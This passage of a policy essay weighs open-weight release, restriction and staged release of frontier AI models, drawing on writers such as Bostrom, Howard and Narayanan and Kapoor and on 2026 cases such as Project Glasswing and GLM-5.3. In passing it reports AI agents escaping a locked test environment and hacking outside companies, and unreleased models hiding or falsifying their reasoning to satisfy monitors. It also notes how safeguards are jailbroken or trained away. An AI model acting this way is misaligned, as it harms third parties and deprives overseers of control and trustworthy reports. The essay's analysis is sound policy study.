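But source code is text that people wrote, so a programmer who finds a security hole can usually point to the faulty lines, explain what they do and propose better ones. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them to find where the model learned to write malware. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, argued on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the term "open source" cannot meaningfully apply to AI systems.

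Researchers can learn a great deal from a model's weights, though more by experiment than by reading them. They can run any test without the developer's permission, watch activity inside the network as it produces an answer, and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can also repeat each other's experiments on a model that the developer cannot quietly change. A hosted service allows much less of this scrutiny.

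The comparison with other software is weakest on fixing flaws. People patch a web server because a security flaw would hurt them, but someone running a copy of an AI model may want the flaw. If a researcher discovers that a few hours of retraining will make an open model help with cyberattacks, honest users can switch to a safer version, but attackers have learned a useful technique.

Outsiders can find flaws in hosted models too. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Amazon's researchers later found the bypass. The model's owner could act on what they found. But the owner can also decide who examines the model and how closely, and the public mostly has to take the results on trust.

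### Single points of failure, and one admission

The signatories also argue that closed models are not safe by default. Attackers can breach them, and the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a whole economy runs on three or four such models, each becomes a single point of failure. The June order demonstrated this risk when one letter to one company stopped a service worldwide.

No one can switch off an open-weight model for everyone, but a flaw in a popular one still spreads to the products built on it. Using many different models, whether open or closed, protects society against that kind of failure. Open weights can add to that variety, but they can also lead everyone to build on the same free model.

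The letter's signatories concede that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need capable models too, and that protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

That standard suits harms that society can recover from. If a model makes phishing emails cheaper, regulators can look at the damage and respond. The standard works badly when neither the harm nor the release can be reversed, as with a downloadable biology model. The signatories discuss cyberattacks but not biology, and they do not explain what would make a restriction timely instead of premature.

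### Howard's argument about the full model

The case for open weights does not depend on the companies that signed. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a deeper version of it three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). His essay responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the developers of the most capable models.

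Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. The only way to be sure that the public won't misuse a powerful model is therefore to withhold it and offer a narrow, filtered service instead. But people inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will try to get full access too, by spending the $100 million or so that training then cost, or by bribery, blackmail and theft. He expects this to produce a world of "haves" and "have-nots", with governments, big companies and organised crime among the haves.

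Howard also argues against licensing AI as a precaution. If AI turns out to be useful but limited, licensing will have been unnecessary, though the damage will be tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will have given a small group control of it, which may be impossible to undo. He would rather regulate how people use models, hold wrongdoers liable, and secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers.

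The strongest part of this argument is the gap between the full model and the filtered service, which is hard to answer from OpenAI's side of the debate. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are close to what Howard described, with one model behind both, a guarded version for the public and a freer one for approved partners. If wide access is meant to prevent a few people from holding much more power than everyone else, a filtered service only partly achieves this.

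Howard's alternative is less persuasive. He argues that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use "the full power of AI" to create and protect if everyone had it. That is surely true, but one person with a pathogen could still do irreversible harm unless the others had built defences in time. He also argued that society had time to wait, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That argument looks much weaker now that Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

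### Does restriction make society more fragile?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy from nearly the opposite view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will spread gradually and remain under human control. They object to "nonproliferation", their term for policies that try to limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include licences to build models, export controls and bans on open weights.

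Narayanan and Kapoor think capable models will spread despite policies meant to keep them scarce, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. A society that has relied on scarcity will then be poorly prepared when somebody steals a model's weights or a hostile state trains its own. With fewer suppliers, more products also share the same flaws. They cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines ran the same software.

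Their other reason is that harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the email could be identical. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which act after the email is sent, are therefore better defences. For biological weapons, they would control materials and equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

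In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions need especially strong justification when they anticipate harm that has not happened, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The government eventually abandoned those attempts, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

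It is less clear that restriction *causes* the fragility. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that it draws attention away from sturdier defences, but they blame the lack of those defences on the US federal government being bad at ordinary policymaking. Publishing more weights would not fix that, and schools, hospitals and power grids would need the missing defences sooner. Restriction might also allow time to build them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may help "in the short run", though they expect it to gain a few months at most.

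A supporter of open weights cannot simply add this argument to Howard's. Howard's case is strongest if AI becomes so powerful that whoever holds it can dominate everyone else, and Narayanan and Kapoor assume that it will not. They concede that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend "cautiously" supporting such releases, while staying ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could then block the next release, but the models already published would stay in circulation.

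## The case for restricting the most capable models

Safety advocates accept most AI releases and want to restrict only the few most capable models. They argue that most models can do only limited damage, so society gains from sharing them and can correct whatever goes wrong. Above some level of capability, however, a single release could let someone do irreversible harm. If a hosted model helped someone start an epidemic, for instance, switching off the model would not end the epidemic. Advocates therefore argue that the decision on whether to restrict such models has to come before release, and that a developer that cannot rule out the danger should wait until defences exist.

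The argument for restriction assumes that models can reach a level of capability that justifies it, and that people will recognise that level in time. Neither assumption is obviously true. Early versions of the argument were mostly theoretical because no model was then capable enough to test them on.

### The option to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from a view much like Altman's. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quoted OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who had said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to take control of the future. He also thought that almost any increase in openness was good in the near term, because it spreads useful software at little cost.

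He worried about the final stretch before superintelligence. If every lab works from the same published code and ideas, the leading labs will be close together, and the one in front can't pause without losing its lead. Suppose a lab needs six months to build and test the controls for a system that otherwise works. A lab two years ahead of its rivals can take those six months and still be first, but a lab only two months ahead would lose the lead to someone less careful. A safety method that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. With enough labs near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls.

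Bostrom doubted that many rival AIs would keep one another in check, partly because labs that share code may build systems with the same flaw. He tentatively judged that a closer race would increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But he saw a real benefit in letting outside researchers work on the labs' safety problems.

Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and research, so his argument is mainly about what developers share with each other. It applies better to open weights than to public access to a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete closely even though they keep the weights of their best models private, so withholding finished models from the public would not by itself give anyone the option to pause.

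A lab could share its systems freely while they were weak and stop when they became dangerous, but Bostrom noted in the same paper that a lab with such a policy could not credibly promise to share the most advanced AI. Hosted access can be withdrawn in the same way. OpenAI therefore cannot both keep the power to withdraw a dangerous model and guarantee that the public will always have what the company has, and safety advocates would choose the power to withdraw.

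### An invention nobody can put back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a drawn ball back.

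In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but physics students would have worked out the secret sooner or later. Out of millions of people, a few would then have used it, from hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

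Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing mass harm and at cooperating with each other. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

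A technology can threaten civilisation even if using it takes more than a battery and a pane of glass. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but civilisation probably would not last long if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions. An AI model that gave amateurs expert help could let such a team do work that would otherwise require a state laboratory.

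Restricting access to the most capable models may be worthwhile only if the restriction is severe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how few such people would be enough to cause one. The same reasoning applies to the number of people with access to a model. Cutting that number from 500 million to 250 million would achieve little, but cutting it to a few thousand vetted people might achieve a great deal.

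In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warned that "bad cases make bad law". He has a point, since a story about batteries shows that a danger is conceivable but not how likely it is. Advocates of restriction now have somewhat better evidence, at least for software. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades. It limited a preview to vetted organisations, a little over 40 of them according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). This is evidence of a new capability, but it isn't yet the record of rising damage that Hanson asked for.

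Bostrom expected restriction to have limited effect. He called censorship of dangerous knowledge "at best a stopgap", and restricting materials works only while they are scarce. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so it can be restricted in much the way uranium enrichment can, but running a published model takes far fewer. For biology, Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Hosted access similarly lets people use an AI model without having their own copy.

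### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer means well, a dangerous AI model may get out, because it takes only one developer to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using a simple theoretical model. In it, several people can each take the same action on their own, and each will do so only if they believe it would do more good than harm. Their estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it should.

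Suppose that releasing an AI model would do net harm, with a true value of −1, and that each developer estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One developer will misjudge the release as beneficial about 16% of the time. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*.

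| Developers who could release the model | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless. Real developers also stand to make money, which would push their estimates up. But developers who read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes, so the risk would grow more slowly than in the table.

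Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person act less readily than their own judgement suggests. If actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary about as much as the errors in people's estimates, then two people should each act only when they estimate the value at 0.54 or more. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Such a rule could have helped in 1859, when many people were in a position to bring wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin was the one who thought that a few "could do little harm", and the rabbits he brought became the country's most hated pest.

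The same mathematics also counts against giving everyone a veto. If four regulators must all approve an AI model whose true value is +1, there is a 50% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example. The mathematics therefore supports deciding together, but not always letting the most cautious government decide.

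The historical record may support acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record does not bear out their principle. An advocate of the principle can reply that the record contains only mistakes that civilisation survived, because nobody would be left to study the others. That is true, but it means that no amount of good experience could count against the argument, which should worry its supporters a little.

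### An early proposal for AI models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to open weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits so far, and said they were not claiming that any existing model was too risky. But they expected that some models in the near future would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Society could open them later, once it had better defences.

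Some advocates of restriction wanted developers to test a model in the form an attacker might give it. Since anyone can retrain a published model, testers need to retrain it before release to see which dangerous abilities they can add or uncover. A safety filter is little evidence that a published model is safe, because users may be able to disable it. Users of Stable Diffusion's first version could do so easily, so Stability AI later removed inappropriate images from the training data instead.

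Seger and colleagues also asked developers to say what they hoped to gain by publishing a model, and whether a less risky option would achieve it. For example, safety researchers could get deeper access through a special interface. Trusted companies could download a model after identity checks, with a unique fingerprint in each copy to help trace leaks. But a developer may favour friendly researchers, and researchers can study only what it allows. Seger and colleagues therefore suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access.

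The paper gives no threshold at which the policy should change. It describes extreme risk as "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions", which explains the worry but would not help an official decide whether to approve a particular model.

### Amodei's position in July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most prominent recent statement of the case on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter defending open weights. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weights models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He thought a rule against American companies using Chinese open models would shield American AI firms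 from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He wants mandatory testing, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, and said that tests should settle such questions.

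Tests can show whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but not how quickly a country would detect the outbreak and produce a vaccine. The statement doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or specify what happens to a model that fails. Anthropic admits that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it. Amodei thinks China may agree, since biological weapons threaten it too.

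### A petition from inside the labs

The next day, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The petition had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison.

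Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei both signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face.

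Pachocki had co-written OpenAI's June plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. His signature is consistent with that plan, which already allowed for a coordinated slowdown. The petition is about how fast companies build new systems, including those they never release, whereas Altman's argument is about who may use the results, so someone can consistently support both.

The signatures are evidence of what some well-placed people fear, though the signers are a small share of the industry. According to a tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They include many senior employees. The request was also mild enough for people with different views to support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained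 that the petition was "softpedaling" and that security measures would be no use against machines that improve themselves.

One signatory, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the reason that people can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If so, a model could pass every alignment test and still be unsafe to release, which would be awkward for Amodei's proposal.

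### Models that may never come out

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever safely release certain models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

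Mills's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed. Their doubts carry some weight because they work in or around companies that earn money by releasing models. The companies' public statements are consistent with those doubts. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

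These fears are mostly about accidents, whereas the earlier arguments were mostly about misuse. Keeping a model from the public does much less to prevent accidents than misuse. OpenAI had not released the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a developer cannot control its own model, restricting access is not enough, and the remaining choices are to contain the model much better or not to train it at all.

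### Does restriction serve incumbents?

Critics of restriction say it protects the leading companies. Amodei denies that protecting Anthropic's business is his goal, and his opposition to a ban on Chinese models is some evidence that he means it, because a ban would have hurt Anthropic's competitors. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from all testing.

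That addresses the worry about small developers better than the worry about large developers of open models. A company whose hosted model fails a test can add filters, monitor its users and try again. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so a developer whose open model fails may have to retrain it or give up publishing it. The same test would therefore burden developers of open models more. This may be justified, because open models are riskier in this respect, but it would still help companies that sell hosted access.

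Seger and colleagues reply that publishing weights can also strengthen a leading company. Outsiders improve the model for free, the company adds their best ideas to its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools.

Withheld models pose a harder problem because their developers can still use them. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer to outsiders. Its staff used the model "heavily" for coding and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. A company can use such a model to improve the next one, much as Howard predicted in 2023. Advocates who want to prevent this need limits on what developers do internally as well as on what they release. Unlike Amodei's call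 for testing before release, "Pacing the Frontier" is a step towards such limits.

### Who would the gatekeepers be?

Restriction also requires someone who can be trusted with the power to decide. A government used this power in secret when it issued the order against Fable 5, and several of Mills's sources feared that executives at the AI companies they worked for would put profit before safety. If they are right, that is a reason for outside control of AI companies and an equally good reason not to leave the most powerful models with them.

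Advocates of restriction can answer that a gatekeeper already exists, because before any release the developer alone has the model and decides what to do with it. Public rules would at least let others challenge that decision. Seger and colleagues list several ways to do this, from citizens' assemblies to a "golden share" in an AI company, which a trust would hold on the public's behalf and which could outvote all other shares. Voters would also need to know that a model exists before they could decide what to do about it. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July petition, wanted democratic decisions about the pace of AI and said that these would need much more openness about training and internal use.

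These proposals are reasonable, but most have not been put into practice. In June 2026 the US government was already choosing who could use the strongest models, and no citizens' assembly had any say. The case for restriction is much weaker if democratic control never follows the restrictions.

### The same fear as Altman's

Safety advocates also fear permanent tyranny. Amodei's primary concern, ahead of misuse, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for lasting military superiority or extreme repression. He doesn't think public access would prevent this. According to Anthropic's statement, the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Citizens could do little about that with a chatbot, or even with a downloaded model.

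Amodei would instead deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so that it cannot overtake the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, also wants America to stay ahead. But he warned in June that restricting access to the country's best models would undercut the strategy for doing so, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Amodei's policy would leave the strongest AI in American hands, which protects people from tyranny only if the American government and a few American companies remain under democratic control.

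Bostrom's work suggests that wide access could itself lead to tyranny. He argues that if almost anyone could destroy a city, a state could prevent it only by watching everyone. He imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software that alerts the authorities to suspicious behaviour. At $140 a person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He expects the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities were lost. Bostrom admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands could end political progress for good.

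Altman accepts the harms of wide access as necessary to avoid totalitarian control. If Bostrom is right, a bad enough disaster could lead to that control, and supervising a handful of AI companies now would threaten freedom less than supervising billions of people later. But this argument depends on the restrictions working. If the dangerous capability spreads anyway, society could end up with both gatekeepers and mass surveillance.

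## The case for releasing in stages after tests

A middle position keeps broad access as the goal but makes each step towards it depend on tests. A developer gives a new model to a few vetted users, tests it, and gives more people access when the results justify it. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2. Unlike plain restriction, this policy gives the public the model once it passes. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argued that developers should publish weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated".

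Two companies tried versions of staged release in 2026. Anthropic gave the public most of its new model's capabilities, but kept the hacking abilities for vetted organisations. The Chinese company Z.ai held back a model's weights for about two weeks and then published them.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Eleven launch partners got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. Partners were to use the model for defence, for example by searching their own code for flaws or staging mock attacks on their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after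 which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also said it expected many rivals to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

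A week later the public got Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users got nearly the full model. Biologists did not, because the classifiers diverted most questions in their field, including harmless ones. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 instead.

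It is unclear how Anthropic decided that the safeguards were ready. On 2 June it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June it called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". As evidence, it cited more than 1,000 hours of testing by outsiders competing for rewards, none of whom found a universal jailbreak (one that works on any request). But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. The government issued its order about the Amazon bypass three days after the launch.

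Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it may simply have accepted cruder ones. It admitted that Fable 5's safeguards blocked more harmless work than it would have liked. Neither announcement gave a score that the safeguards had to reach, so readers couldn't check whether they justified the model's wider release.

Anthropic has since enlarged the group with access but still vets its members. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access that security teams can apply for. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is also available only to vetted organisations.

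### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it to find security flaws, among other things, and wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%.

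Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing safety assessments with selected security partners and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner isn't a fully independent judge, since Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote a risk framework together.

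Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), although *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze, dates the files to three days earlier. The licence lets almost anyone use, change and sell the model. Companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to it. That condition covers the biggest cloud companies, which a government could hold to account anyway, but not a criminal with a private copy. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads.

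Z.ai had also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. It can do that on its own service, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people use or modify the published weights.

The model card has scores on more than a dozen benchmarks but no results from the two weeks of safety testing. It also doesn't specify what result would have stopped the release. Before the assessments were complete, Z.ai had announced roughly when it would publish the weights. It could have changed its mind, but a company that has announced a release date has a strong reason to find that its model passed.

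### Rules for deciding

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes leaving most models open. National AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish the methods for testing models against them. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a closed environment where they can use the model without getting the weights.

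Özcan and colleagues don't say what the thresholds should be. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to those models. In those cases their policy would be the same as permanent restriction.

In a more detailed framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. A model is too risky to publish when the first three create more risk than society could handle. Since nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights, an open model should count as too risky at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

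Before publication, the developer should test a retrained version of the model, as some advocates of restriction also wanted, and give outside auditors full access to the weights. It should then estimate the model's marginal risk. A model that outperforms the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them needs much less. If the developer later changes the training data or gives the model new tools, it should retest the affected parts.

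The results put the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Result of the assessment | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if others modify the model for harmful uses | Publish the weights and monitor their effects as far as possible |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers only, or offer hosted access while deciding about the weights |
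| Red | The model crosses a "red line", for example in cyberattacks or biology | Suspend or postpone release and assess the model again |

A red result may also mean restricting development. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) cites advice from NIST, the US standards agency, that development should stop while a system presents catastrophic risks.

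Under these rules, Z.ai should have published GLM-5.3 without restrictions only if the model was in the green zone, meaning that its risk was acceptable even with the safeguards removed. It may have been in that zone, since it was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks. But Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, present the release as an example of good practice without giving the test results or the zone.

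### How long safeguards on open weights last

The yellow zone's precautions mostly depend on the developer controlling access. Once a model's weights are published, the only safeguards that stay with every copy are those trained into the weights, and a skilled team can usually remove them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people made hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, even though OpenAI had delayed its release for extra safety tests.

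Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that this tends to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, so later training can bring it back. Such defences can also look more durable in tests than they are. The problem may get worse as models grow, because removing safeguards increases a larger model's dangerous ability more than a smaller one's.

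Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. A model can't recover knowledge it never had, and in several recent studies, models trained on filtered data were much harder to turn to harmful uses and did no worse on unrelated tasks. A user can still give such a model the missing information, however, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which abilities. Filtering is probably more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer might remove specialised texts on pathogens and still have a useful general model, but finding security flaws takes much the same skills as ordinary programming.

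Other researchers are trying to isolate dangerous abilities in parts of a model that the developer could withhold, or to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with permission. The first method has worked only in small models, and nobody has demonstrated the second on a frontier model. For now, safeguards on open weights can prevent accidents and deter casual wrongdoers. A developer who expects determined attackers should decide whether to release the weights based on what the model can do without those safeguards.

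### Who gets in first

Some critics object that vetting favours large organisations and gives AI companies power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the best models. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while rivals outside the programme could not use Mythos. Z.ai used this objection to promote GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too.

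One argument for Anthropic's choice of partners is that a few organisations maintain software that everyone uses. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a small clinic can install the patch without using Mythos itself. Anthropic later announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

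This defence doesn't help a hospital that runs its own custom software or has no staff time to install patches. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The company has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That could stop an AI company from favouring its friends, but small organisations would still need money and staff to use the tools.

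### Whether a short delay protects anyone

Advocates of restriction complain instead that Z.ai made attackers wait only two weeks. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern is reasonable. A head start helps defenders only if they can repair flaws before attackers get the same tool, and many organisations need longer than two weeks.

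A supporter of staged release can reply that the delay is also for testing. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is too dangerous to publish, in which case the developer can withhold the weights. This is a good argument for a delay that can be extended. It would be more convincing in Z.ai's case if the company had announced in advance what would make it wait longer.

Supporters of open weights see a greater danger in temporary restrictions that never end. The Batch contrasts Z.ai's brief delay with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cybersecurity models. Anthropic did release most of Mythos's abilities to the public after two months, and it has since admitted more defenders. But it hasn't said what would end the vetting, so a small security firm can't tell whether it will get access later or is permanently excluded.

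### What the law requires

In the United States, testing before release is voluntary under the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, notes that the order requires no licence, permit or clearance.

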